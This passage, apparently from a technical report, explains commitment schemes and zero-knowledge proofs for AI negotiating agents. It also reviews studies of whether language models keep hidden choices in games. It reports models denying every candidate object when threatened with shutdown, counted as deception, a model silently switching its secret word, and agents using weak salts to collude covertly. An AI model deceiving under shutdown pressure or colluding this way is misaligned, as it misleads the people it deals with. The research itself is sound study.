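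But Alice learns the result before Bob does. *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, by Beimel, Omri and Orlov, considers the case where Bob responds to a refusal by tossing a fresh coin on his own. Alice wins the first toss half the time and opens her commitment. Otherwise she refuses, and the new coin gives her the car half the time. Her chance of winning is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, the best she can do in this protocol. If Bob instead repeated the whole procedure after her first refusal, and tossed his own coin only after a second one, she could raise her chance to 7/8.

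The simplest remedy is to treat a refusal as a loss. Alice then gains nothing by refusing, and her chance is 1/2 again. Blum relied on a judge, who could demand the signed messages and force the parties to complete the protocol. In the price example, the agents could agree that a seller who doesn't open must sell for 1, but somebody would have to enforce that sale or hold a deposit. Such a rule also punishes an honest seller whose computer crashed, and a buyer could profit by blocking the seller's last message.

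Treating refusal as a loss works because Bob knows which result Alice wants. If he doesn't, or if she would pay to make him lose, he needs a coin she can't influence in either direction. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that this is impossible for two parties who only exchange messages and must each produce a result even if the other quits. If honest parties always agree on the result after r rounds, one of them can shift the other's result away from even odds by at least 1/(8r + 2) just by choosing when to quit. With 100 rounds, a cheater can make one result at least 50.12% likely.

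In Cleve's proof, each party has a fallback bit, which it outputs if the other party quits. Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent, so if both are fair, they agree half the time. At the end they always agree, so some message in between must make agreement noticeably more likely. The party about to send that message checks its own fallback bit. If the bit is the one it wants, it sends the message and then quits, which makes the other party more likely to output the same bit. Otherwise, it quits without sending the message.

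More rounds can make the bias small but not remove it. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, presents a two-party protocol whose bias with r rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/r, matching Cleve's limit. As Beimel and colleagues describe it, the parties receive meaningless random bits until a secret round, after which every bit is the real result. A cheater gains only by quitting in that round, and has about one chance in r of guessing it. With more than two parties, an honest majority can make the bias negligible.

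### Commitments in game theory

A commitment scheme is meant to replace a sealed envelope, but this creates a problem for game theory. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, explain the problem with a small game. Player 1 puts 0 or 1 in an envelope, player 2 picks 0 or 1, and player 1 then opens or destroys the envelope. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if it opens the envelope and the numbers differ. Otherwise it loses a point. In equilibrium, both players choose 0 or 1 with equal probability.

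Suppose player 1 uses a commitment scheme instead of an envelope. Standard game theory puts no limit on how much the players can compute, so player 2 could find the hidden number by brute force and win every time. Halpern and colleagues therefore consider a sequence of games with increasingly long keys, and allow only strategies that a program can carry out in time at most polynomial in the key length. In a *computational Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another such strategy. They allow negligible gains because there may be no best strategy. Player 2 might always do slightly better by spending a little longer trying to break the commitment.

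Halpern and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the envelope game has a counterpart in the commitment game. If player 2 had a program that earned noticeably more than it could against an envelope, the program would have to respond differently to a sealed 0 and a sealed 1. Anyone could then use the program to tell the two apart, which contradicts the hiding property. The result lets a designer study the agents' incentives as if they had real envelopes and check the cryptography separately. However, the theorem describes what happens as keys grow, so choosing a key length requires concrete estimates like Rotem's.

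The commitment game can also have equilibria that the envelope game lacks. Suppose both players win a point if their numbers match. With envelopes, they can be sure of matching only if they always use the same number. With commitments, player 1 can choose a number at random but draw its key from a short list that player 2 knows. Player 2 then finds the number by trying each possible number with each key on the list, and always matches it. Agents that are supposed to bid independently could use weak salts to collude in the same way, and every opening would still pass the check.

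The same paper offers a way to discourage refusal without a judge. In the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting, each client values their own favourite slot at 3 and the other's at 1. The assistants could use a commitment to run a coin toss between the two favourites, so each client would expect 2 on average. If the first assistant refuses to open its commitment, both choose the second client's favourite, so refusing never gives the first client more than opening would. The penalty is also believable, because once one assistant is choosing that slot, the other does best to choose it too. Halpern and colleagues contrast this with an earlier protocol whose punishment was not believable because it could also hurt the punisher. Their method needs a suitable equilibrium to fall back on, and a one-off sale may not have one.

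### After the opening

A commitment prevents an agent from switching its choice if the agent makes only one, sends it before the other side moves and has good reason to open it. As with the sealed stock figure, a valid opening doesn't show that the committed value was true, so 640 may not be the lowest price the seller would have accepted. The opening also doesn't make the seller deliver the goods.

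The scheme also assumes that the agent has chosen a value and stored it with its salt. A language model that says it has picked a number may not have done so, which would leave no value to hash.

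## Whether a language model has a hidden choice to commit to

Suppose a user tells a language model to choose a number between 1 and 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) explains why this answer doesn't show that the model had chosen 7 at the start. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. If two conversations have the same text up to the answer, the model is in the same state in both. If it then answers 7 in one and 4 in the other, the difference arose only when it drew the answer.

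The paper calls it an error of *deferred commitment* to treat such an answer as evidence of an earlier choice. The model may still lean strongly towards 7 from the start, but it would lean the same way in every game with that opening, and later messages can change that leaning.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's secret choice changes. The researchers told a model to pick one of ten numbers in secret and answer yes/no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which number the model had picked. GPT-4o changed its number after 43% of turns and at least once in every game, even though they had turned off random token sampling, as they did for most models. Its yes/no answers never contradicted one another. Luo and colleagues describe this as a hidden goal that drifts, but the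 same results would appear if the model had no goal and made up a number that fit its earlier answers each time it was asked.

### Where a choice could be stored

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) lists the places where a chat service could keep a secret number. The model's weights, the values it learned in training, are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. The service gives the model the transcript again at every turn, but the user can read the transcript. The service also caches intermediate results to save time, but these are determined entirely by the text and the weights, so they can't contain a choice that the model never wrote down. Long-term memory features store facts about users, who can inspect them.

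That leaves hidden reasoning, the text that many models write before replying. Services have often discarded it between turns (OpenAI, *Reasoning models*), but newer interfaces can keep it. Models that keep earlier reasoning by default include Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later versions of both (Anthropic, *Context windows*), as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash and later models (Google Cloud, *Thought signatures*). OpenAI has an option to carry reasoning forward (*Conversation state*), which according to OpenRouter works only with GPT-5.6 and newer.

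When its reasoning is kept, a model can privately record its number there, but it may instead reply "DONE" without reasoning at all. Even a recorded number isn't binding. The developer receives the reasoning as an encrypted block and sends it back with each new message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's newest models reject a block if the developer has changed the earlier messages, but the developer can have the block removed and continue. A seller's developer could erase a choice this way without the buyer seeing any sign of it.

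### Why the transcript is not enough

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks in which an agent picks a secret at the start and then answers every message by a rule that depends on the secret. A *public-only* agent has no private memory, so it draws each reply from probabilities π(reply | H, x), where H is the transcript so far and x is the latest message. The paper proves that no such agent can guarantee both that the transcript leaves at least two secrets possible until the end and that all its replies fit one fixed secret.

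Suppose a game of Hangman has reached the pattern "_ a _ e", which fits both "cake" and "game", and the player guesses K. The host must fill in the K if its word is "cake" and say there isn't one if its word is "game". A public-only agent has the same transcript and the same guess in either case, so it gives each reply with the same probability whichever word it was supposed to have, and it can't always be right for both words. Writing the word in the transcript would solve the problem but reveal it to the player.

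The proof assumes that the agent can hold any of several secrets. An agent that always played "planet" could answer consistently from the transcript alone, but anyone who knew its habit would know the word. Real models have similar habits. When Baldelli and colleagues asked models to reveal their words, GPT-OSS 120B heavily favoured "planet", and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B named "python" most often.

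### Copying the conversation

To test whether a model had a fixed secret, Baldelli and colleagues let a scripted player take four turns and then copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was one of five candidates, naming a single candidate each time. All five fitted the transcript, and one was the secret the model had revealed. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed secret, rejected the other four and had not already given the secret away.

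The tasks were Hangman and a medical exercise in which the model has a hidden illness and a trainee asks about symptoms. The table gives the range of pass rates across four open-weight models, with 50 conversations for each combination of model, task and memory system.

| Memory design | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Four existing systems that store and look up past conversation | 0–14% | 0–50% |
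| All earlier reasoning kept | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes that the model edits when it decides to | 6–92% | 10–68% |
| Private notes that a separate step updates every turn | 30–100% | 16–96% |

The existing memory systems did poorly because they mostly stored what the two sides had said, and nobody had said the secret. The private notes could record it in a line such as "Secret word: planet". The best version rewrote the whole note after every turn and passed 76–100% of Hangman games. The notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space needed to keep all the reasoning. Diagnosis was harder. Qwen3 32B passed no more than 20% of the time with any design, and it often failed because it named the illness openly.

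A pass doesn't prove that the model had stored a choice, because a model that names the same disease every time can pass without remembering anything. This may explain part of the 50% score that one of the existing memory systems reached on diagnosis with GPT-OSS 120B, which strongly preferred sarcoidosis.

In November 2025, the commercial products ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also played Hangman as if they had a word, but answered that they had none when asked directly. Gemini's reasoning summary showed that it had picked "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the player asked whether there was an A, its reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and it answered no.

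Without memory, GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, including the word it had just revealed in another copy. Because the model had no stored word to lie about, these denials only looked like lies. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making models write their chosen object in a separate field of every reply. They then copied the game and asked about each possible object in a separate copy. With no stakes, no model denied every object. When the instructions said that losing meant being shut down, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. Marioriyad and colleagues count these denials as deception, but their score uses only the yes/no answers, so it would also count a model that switched objects by writing a different one in each copy.

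### A game that exposes contradictions

Kocakir and Ugurdag studied Bulls and Cows, in which a host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and a player tries to guess it. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2. The first digit can't be zero, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible numbers. A computer can check them all after every answer, and if none fits all the answers so far, the host has contradicted itself.

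If the host is honest and the player always guesses a number that is still possible, the median count of remaining numbers falls to 3,864 after the first guess, 542 after the second, 53.5 after the third, 5 after the fourth and 1 after the fifth. A host that has not chosen a number can therefore give almost any first answer, but by the middle of the game most answers would contradict its earlier ones.

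The researchers simulated four kinds of host that have no number:

- The *memoryless* host gives an answer that would be plausible for the latest guess alone. It had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 52% after four, 79% after five and 98% after six. By the seventh turn it had done so in every game.
- The *mixed* host takes the history into account on only some turns. If it does so 95% of the time, 12% of games still contain a contradiction. The figure is 24% at 90% and 41% at 80%, because no later answer can repair a mistake.
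- The *superposition* host picks one of the remaining numbers at random on every turn and answers as if that were the secret. It never contradicts itself.
- The *evil* host gives whichever answer leaves the most numbers possible. It never contradicts itself either.

On 26 November 2026 the researchers played five games in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice. A web page read the guesses aloud, always choosing a number that fitted every earlier answer. In every game ChatGPT said it had picked a number and then contradicted itself, first at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6 respectively. In the fourth game, only 73685 fitted its first six answers, but when the page guessed that number, ChatGPT replied +2 instead of confirming it.

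At the end of each game, the page stopped guessing and asked for the number. ChatGPT named a number in four of the five games and said in the other that it had forgotten. A host with a real number could also contradict itself by making scoring mistakes, but each number that ChatGPT named conflicted with most of its answers, and one conflicted with all eight. The simulated host that best matched ChatGPT was a mixed one that took the history into account on about 30% of turns. Five games on one account are too few for a precise estimate. ChatGPT's memory feature was on, though it evidently did not supply a number.

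### Hosts that decide late

More capable models might avoid these contradictions, but they could do so without choosing a number in advance. In simulations of 300 games per host, games with the honest host and games with the superposition host both lasted 5.92 guesses on average.

The two averages match because the two hosts give every series of answers with the same probability. For example, if the first guess is 12345, ten of the 27,216 numbers would score +3−2. An honest host with a random number gives that answer with probability 10/27,216, and so does a host that picks a number only after hearing the guess. The same reasoning applies to each later answer. The player therefore can't tell from the answers which host it faces, however many games it observes. It could tell by copying the conversation, because copies of the late-deciding host would name different numbers, but an agent in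 a negotiation can't usually copy its opponent.

The superposition host misleads the player about when it chose, but doesn't make the game any harder. The evil host does make it harder by adapting its number to each guess, which is in effect switching. Its games lasted 8.37 guesses on average, 41% longer, and only 2 of 300 ended before the eighth guess. A player could become suspicious after many long games, but a single game of eight guesses wouldn't prove that the host was switching, since the honest host's longest game was also eight.

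### Commit-Score-Reveal

Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a protocol called Commit-Score-Reveal, which moves the secret and the scoring out of the model.

1. Before the first guess, a server draws the number and a 128-bit salt from a cryptographic random number generator.
2. The server stores both in a sealed slot, which it can write only once and the model can't read. It publishes the salted hash.
3. For each guess, the model passes the digits to the server. Code on the server computes the score, and the model reads it out.
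4. At the end, the server reveals the number and the salt, and the user's app checks them against the hash.

Drawing the number outside the model avoids predictable favourites such as "planet". If the number is kept in a slot the model can't read, a persistent user can't talk the model into revealing it. The final check exposes a server that changed the number. The user should also rescore every guess, because the hash alone wouldn't reveal a wrong score or show that the model misread a correct one.

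In the voice version, the model reads out only the first eight characters of the hash. These contain 32 bits, so a dishonest server could pick another number and find a salt that produces the same eight characters in about four billion attempts. The user therefore needs the full hash, which Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest showing in the app.

The researchers also consider putting the number in a hidden instruction to the model. This is simpler and gives the model a fixed number, but the model still has to score the guesses itself and may leak the number. The user also cannot check that the number stayed the same. The researchers have not yet compared ChatGPT Voice with and without Commit-Score-Reveal.

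### A reserve price

Kocakir and Ugurdag note that negotiations with a private reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept, also require hidden information. Suppose an owner tells a selling agent to choose its own minimum and keep it secret. If the model doesn't write a minimum down, it may not have one when an offer of 700 arrives. It could then announce a minimum of 690, and nothing in the conversation would contradict it. The buyer would be no better off than Vieweg would have been if Goethe had rewritten his note after reading Vieweg's offer.

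Commit-Score-Reveal suggests a remedy. The owner gives a price of 640 to a separate program, which commits to it. When the buyer offers 700, the program completes the sale at 640. The model can discuss the goods and relay the offer, but it doesn't decide whether to accept.

If the model did decide, it could reject 700 despite the sealed price, and opening the commitment would only expose this afterwards. The commitment therefore binds the program around the model, and only as far as that program controls the sale. If the model says in the chat that it will never go below 800, that is still cheap talk.

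Hiding the price from the model also prevents it from leaking the price as Böttiger did. But a model that doesn't know the price may propose 600, so the program has to block counteroffers below 640. The program's answers can leak the price too. If the buyer could make non-binding offers, it could find any price between 1 and 1,000 in about ten attempts by halving the remaining range each time. Goethe's rule of a single binding offer avoids this. The buyer can check the opening itself, but it needs separate evidence that the seller's server is running this program.

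## Zero-knowledge proofs about a rule that stays secret

A hash commitment works well when a sale goes through, because the seller opens it and the buyer pays the sealed price. It works less well when the offer is too low. Suppose the sealed minimum is 640 and the buying agent offers 600. The selling agent can prove that it refused honestly only by opening the commitment, which reveals its minimum and weakens its position in the next round. Otherwise, the buyer has to take the refusal on trust.

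A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the selling agent show that the sealed price is above 600 without revealing anything else about it. Such a proof involves a *prover* (here the seller) and a *verifier* (here the buyer), and it has three properties:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of making the verifier accept.
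- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Cryptographers make this precise by requiring that the verifier could have produced messages just like the prover's on its own, without knowing the secret.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people often use "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are only *succinct*, meaning short and quick to check. A succinct proof can leak part of the secret, so an agent with a secret rule needs a proof that is also zero-knowledge.

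### A commitment small enough to work by hand

Canetti and colleagues build their examples on a commitment that suits such proofs. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. For example, with the prime 23 and the public numbers g = 2 and h = 3, the seller commits to the bit 0 by raising 2 to a secret random power from 1 to 10 and sending the remainder. To commit to the bit 1, it does the same with 3.

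| Secret exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0: powers of 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Bit 1: powers of 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 |

Both rows contain the same ten numbers. If the seller sends 9, it is equally likely to have computed 2^5 or 3^2. The commitment therefore hides the bit perfectly, even from a buyer with unlimited computing power.

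Binding is weaker. A seller that computed 9 as 2^5 can open it as a 1 only if it also knows that 3^2 gives 9. It could work this out if it knew that 3 = 2^8, because then 3^2 = 2^16, which equals 2^5 since powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. Conversely, anyone who knows both openings can divide 5 by 2 modulo 11 and get 8. Cheating is therefore as hard as finding this 8, which is called the *discrete logarithm* of 3 to the base 2.

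With a modulus of 23, anyone can find the exponent by trying ten powers. Real systems use groups of numbers or of points on a curve, often with about 2^256 elements, where no known method lets an ordinary computer find the exponent in a feasible time. The seller must not choose g and h itself, because it could make h a known power of g and then open every commitment either way. Both should come from a public source of randomness that neither side controls.

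To seal a price, the seller writes it in binary and commits to each bit separately. A price from 0 to 7 takes three commitments, and a price of 640 takes ten.

### Proving something without opening it

The seller can prove that its 9 contains a 0 by showing that it knows an exponent x for which 2^x = 9. The buyer needs a *proof of knowledge*, not just a proof that x exists, because such an exponent exists for each base. A protocol by Claus Schnorr provides this proof in three messages. Exponents are again modulo 11, and the seller's secret exponent is 5.

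1. The seller picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2^3 = 8.
2. The buyer sends a random challenge, say 4.
3. The seller multiplies the challenge by its secret exponent and adds its random number: 4 × 5 + 3 = 23, which is 1 modulo 11. It sends 1.

The buyer checks that 2^1 equals 8 × 9^4 modulo 23. Both equal 2, so it accepts. The buyer can't work out the 5 from the answer, because the seller's random number masks it.

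If the challenge had been 5, the right answer would have been 6. Anyone who can answer both challenges after the same first message can subtract the answers (6 − 1) to get the secret exponent. A seller that doesn't know the exponent can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, so its chance of passing is 1 in 11 here and negligible in a large group.

The exchange reveals nothing else because anyone could have invented it by working backwards. They could choose the challenge 4 and the answer 1, then calculate that the first message has to be 8. As long as the buyer picks its challenges at random, real and invented exchanges look exactly alike. The buyer is convinced only because it knows that the seller sent the 8 before seeing the challenge.

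Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed how to remove the buyer's message. The seller hashes its first message together with everything sent before, and uses the result as the challenge. It can't know the challenge until it has fixed the first message, so it can't design the message to fit the challenge. The number of possible challenges must be huge, because with only 11, the seller could keep trying new first messages until the hash matched the challenge it had prepared for. The security proof for this method relies on the random oracle model, as Rotem's bounds for hash commitments did.

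Hashing also lets anyone check the proof. A record of the interactive version proves nothing to a third party, who can't tell whether the buyer helped to fake it. A hashed proof is therefore useful to an auditor, but also to an extortionist who demands evidence of what an agent did. In the 2023 version of their paper, titled *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*, Canetti and colleagues suggested using interactive checks to stop participants from proving to one another what they had learned.

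### A price above the offer

Now suppose the sealed price is 6, on a scale from 0 to 7, and the buyer offers 4. The seller has to prove that the price is at least 5. In binary, 5, 6 and 7 are 101, 110 and 111, so a price is at least 5 if its first bit is 1 and at least one of the other two bits is 1. The seller can prove the first condition with Schnorr's protocol, by showing that it knows the exponent to which 3 is raised to give the first commitment. For the second condition, it has to show that it knows such an exponent for at least one of the other two commitments, without revealing which.

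A method by Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers does this by running two copies of Schnorr's protocol side by side. The third bit of 110 is 0, so the seller can't answer a random challenge about the third commitment. It writes that copy backwards, using a challenge it chooses itself, say 6. The buyer then sends a number, say 9, and the challenges in the two copies must add up to it. For the second commitment, the seller therefore has to answer a challenge of 3, which it could not have predicted. The buyer can't tell which copy the seller wrote backwards, so it learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7.

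If the buyer had offered 6 or 7, the seller would have opened all three commitments and sold at 6. The same technique works for an auction with a secret reserve price. If the reserve is no higher than the second-highest bid, the seller proves this, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and nobody learns the reserve. Canetti and colleagues estimate that the buyer and seller could run these examples on their smartwatches.

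### Proving that honesty pays

A secret price is a simple *mechanism*, economists' term for a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome. Before they report anything, participants may want to know that the mechanism is *individually rational*, meaning an honest participant never expects to lose by taking part, and *incentive compatible*, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. Normally they would have to read the rule to check this.

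One of the paper's examples shows how a seller can prove incentive compatibility while keeping the rule secret. The seller sets a price s₁ for a 50% chance of getting an item and an additional price s₂ for raising that chance to 100%. The buyer reports how much it values the item. If half that value is below s₁, the buyer gets nothing. If half the value is at least s₁ but below s₂, the buyer pays s₁ for the 50% chance. Otherwise, the buyer pays both prices and gets the item for certain.

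With s₁ = 5 and s₂ = 1, this rule rewards lying. A buyer who values the item at 8 gets nothing if it is honest, because half of 8 is less than 5. If it claims a value of 10, it gets the item for 6 and gains 2. The paper proves that honesty is always the buyer's best strategy if and only if s₁ is no greater than s₂. The seller can therefore commit to each bit of both prices and prove this one inequality before the buyer reports anything.

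A buyer that accepts the proof has no reason to misreport or to guess at the seller's strategy. Secrecy might even help when the participants are human. Canetti and colleagues cite a field experiment by Guillen and Hakimov in which more people reported truthfully when they were told only that honesty was their best strategy than when they also read how the mechanism worked.

If this buyer gets the item for certain, the seller has to reveal s₁ + s₂ without revealing either price. To do this, the seller commits to each carry digit in the addition and proves that each step is correct. The same approach works for any calculation, because a computer breaks every calculation into steps on single bits.

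### Commit and run

The paper's general protocol handles any mechanism that someone can describe in bits.

1. A public source produces random bits, which play the role of g and h.
2. The designer of the mechanism publishes a commitment to the rule and a proof that the rule has the promised properties. The participants check the proof.
3. The participants report their private information.
4. If the mechanism uses chance, the public source produces more random bits.
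5. The designer announces the outcome and proves that the sealed rule produces it from these reports and random bits. The participants check this proof too.

Canetti and colleagues set four requirements. The last three depend on a limit B on how much an attacker can compute and a limit ε on its chance of success.

- *Implementing*: if the designer follows the protocol, the outcome is the one the rule prescribes, and every check passes.
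- *Committing*: a designer that cheats has at most a probability ε of passing both checks with an outcome that doesn't come from a rule with the promised properties, fixed before the participants reported.
- *Hiding*: before the outcome, an attacker can't distinguish between any two rules with the promised properties, except with an advantage of at most ε. Afterwards, the same is true of any two rules that would have given this outcome.
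- *Computationally unobtrusive*: honest parties do little more work than they would with a public rule. As B rises or ε falls, their work grows more slowly than any power of B or 1/ε.

The paper's main theorem is that protocols meeting all four requirements exist for every mechanism, under standard assumptions about which computations are infeasible. The designer must also have a proof, of reasonable length, that its rule has the promised properties. The theorem's proof shows how to turn any program that breaks the hiding or committing requirement into one that solves a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

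An outcome can still reveal the rule, because a zero-knowledge proof can't hide what anyone can calculate from the result. The 2023 version gives an example in which a rule secretly gives some participants' interests more weight than others'. The rule picks the option with the highest weighted total value. To encourage honest reports, it pays each participant the weighted value that the others get from that option, divided by the participant's own weight. If the second of two participants publicly reports a value of 6 for the chosen option, and the first receives a payment of 2, the second's weight must be a third of the first's, so the secret weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

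### Keeping the price secret after a sale

Randomizing the payment can hide more about the price. If the secret price is 6 on the scale from 0 to 7, the seller can charge 8 with probability 6/8 and nothing otherwise. The buyer pays 6 on average, but after the sale the buyer knows only that the price was no higher than its offer and whether it had to pay. A buyer that dislikes risk might object, and one that bought the item many times could estimate the price from how often it paid.

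Neither side should be able to influence this draw. The seller picks a random number from 0 to 7, say 3 (binary 011), and commits to each bit and to its opposite. The buyer then sends its own random number, say 6 (binary 110). Wherever the buyer's number has a 1, the two sides swap the seller's two commitments for that bit, which flips it. The result is 101, or 5. The seller proves that this sealed result is below the sealed price, and the buyer pays 8. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. But the seller learns the result first and could refuse to continue, as Alice could in Blum's coin toss.

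This method could also help the leader in the batch game prove its odds to a follower it meets only once. The leader could seal the odds, prove that the chance of a large batch is above one half, and prove after the follower's choice that it drew its batch fairly. If the leader didn't mind revealing the exact odds, a public coin toss would be simpler.

### Committing to a hidden strategy

The 2023 version also sketches an extension to games with many moves. A player commits to its whole strategy at the start and proves only selected facts about it. With each move, the player proves that the move follows from that strategy and the game so far. Several players can do this at once. Canetti and colleagues left the extension out of the 2026 version for brevity.

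Suppose a buying agent plans to raise its offer by one euro each round and stop at 52. It could commit to this rule without revealing it, prove in zero knowledge that the stopping point is below 60, and attach to every offer a proof that the offer follows the rule. The selling agent would then know that holding out for 60 was pointless, but not that the limit was 52. Revealing this bound gives the buyer some of the influence over the seller that it would lose by hiding the commitment completely.

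The proofs don't force the agent to follow its rule. The agent could offer 53 without a proof, and the seller might accept. The 2023 version therefore limits the idea to players who would suffer severe consequences if their moves contradicted their commitments. The rule must also be simple enough to prove things about, and proving everything a large language model computes takes far more computation than proving a rule about offers.

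The 2026 version works out a related case, in which a client hires an agent under a hidden contract. The client might promise a secret fraction of its net revenue, prove in advance that this makes the agent's effort worthwhile, and later prove that it paid the right amount. The agent never learns the fraction, so several agents working for the same client can't compare terms.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

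In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that agents attach proofs that their individual actions comply with a policy. The two sides agree on the policy openly, but the agent may keep the data behind its action private. A digital signature on a payment order shows who sent it, and a log can show afterwards what happened, but neither proves in advance that the payment complies with the policy.

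Gabbay's method translates the policy into a formula that equals zero if the action complies and is positive if it doesn't. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Since no part can be negative, a sum is zero only if every part is zero, while a product is zero if any part is.

For example, a company might let its purchasing agent pay only supplier 417, and require a manager's approval for payments above 10,000 euros. The formula would be

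(supplier − 417)² + over × (approval − 1)²,

where "over" is 0 for payments within the limit and 1 for larger ones. A payment of 12,000 euros to supplier 417 gives 0 if the approval value is 1, and 1 if it is 0. The bank's system would check the certificate before paying and reject the order if the check failed.

The certificate identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the approved settings for checking, and includes a short proof that some private data would make the formula zero. The proof shows only that such data exist. Anyone can supply the number 1 as an approval value, so a useful policy would require something the agent can't make up, such as the manager's digital signature. The proof doesn't establish whether the data are true.

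The bank doesn't have to trust the agent, inspect it or repeat its calculations. The agent has to prove only that the payment complies, not how its language model chose it. Gabbay's paper is an outline and includes no measurements of how long such proofs would take. It leaves open how to audit the policies and how to test the compiler that translates them into formulas.

### "Acts in good faith"

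A proof needs an exact statement, and many things that people want from a negotiating agent, such as bargaining in good faith, don't have one. A buyer could ask for proof that the selling agent never raises its price after a concession, replies within a minute and accepts any offer above its sealed minimum. An agent could meet all three conditions and still waste the buyer's time by proposing delivery terms that it knows the buyer can't accept.

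Adding more conditions on the agent's messages will not fully solve this. Two agents could send identical messages, one in good faith because it needs those delivery terms and the other because it is stalling. Any formula that depends only on the messages gives the same result for both. A formula could instead refer to the agent's program, but nobody knows how to write "is not stalling" as a condition on a language model's billions of parameters.

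A seller can prove that its rule has even the well-defined properties and still act in bad faith. It could seal the highest possible price, 7, with no intention of selling. This rule is individually rational, since a buyer who pays nothing loses nothing, and incentive compatible, since no false report that gets the item would benefit the buyer. When the buyer reports a value of 4, the seller proves that the price is higher. Every proof is valid, but the seller has learned what the buyer would pay. The buyer could demand a further proof that the price is at most 5, but only if it has thought of this trick.

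If the rule had been public, the buyer might have read it and noticed the problem. Canetti and colleagues accept that their method doesn't suit cases where someone needs to see the rule, for instance to judge whether it follows the spirit of a law as well as the letter. They chose incentive compatibility partly because economists already agree on its formal definition. Gabbay likewise concludes that mathematics, logic and cryptography alone can't ensure that a formal policy matches what people meant by it.

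The parties can agree on measurable substitutes, such as the delivery dates and notice periods often used in contracts. A proof can then replace an audit of those terms. The parties still need another way to settle disputes about conduct the terms don't cover.

### Quantum computers and commitments that must last

A large quantum computer could find discrete logarithms, such as the 8 in 3 = 2^8, in groups of any practical size. Commitments made from powers of g and h would then no longer be binding, but they would still hide their contents perfectly. The proofs in the price example are also perfectly hiding, so someone who recorded the messages today and got a quantum computer in 2040 still couldn't work out the price of an unsold item.

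The general theorem gives a weaker guarantee because it requires the rule to stay hidden only from attackers with limited computing power. If the underlying assumption fails later, old messages could reveal the rule. The construction can use any of four sets of assumptions, and quantum computers threaten the three that depend on factoring or discrete logarithms. The fourth assumes that *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of recovering a secret from equations that contain small random errors, and it involves *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

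On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, for problems on *structured* lattices. The US encryption and signature standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on these lattices, whose extra algebraic regularities make cryptography more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack has an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in the standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptography experts, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

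Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for them. The theorem can use plain LWE, which is based on unstructured lattices. Designers who switch to structured lattices for speed take more risk. CIRG expects the quantum attack to improve. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

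Other findings are still secret. On 2 December, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the government has not said which systems are affected, so developers can't yet tell whether their agents' commitments depend on one of them.

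The danger depends on how long a commitment has to bind. A sale between two agents may be over in seconds, and an attack discovered next year would come too late to change the sealed price. But if a supplier seals a pricing formula for a five-year contract and someone breaks the scheme in the third year, the supplier could forge a proof that the formula gives whatever price it likes.

CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. If a supplier commits to the same formula under two schemes and has to satisfy both, it can cheat only by breaking both. However, the formula leaks if either scheme stops hiding it. The supplier could also renew its commitment by committing to the formula under a newer scheme and proving that the old and new commitments contain the same formula. It would have to do this before anyone could break the old scheme,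 and the buyer would need a reliable record of the date.

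## Checking which program ran and where its data came from

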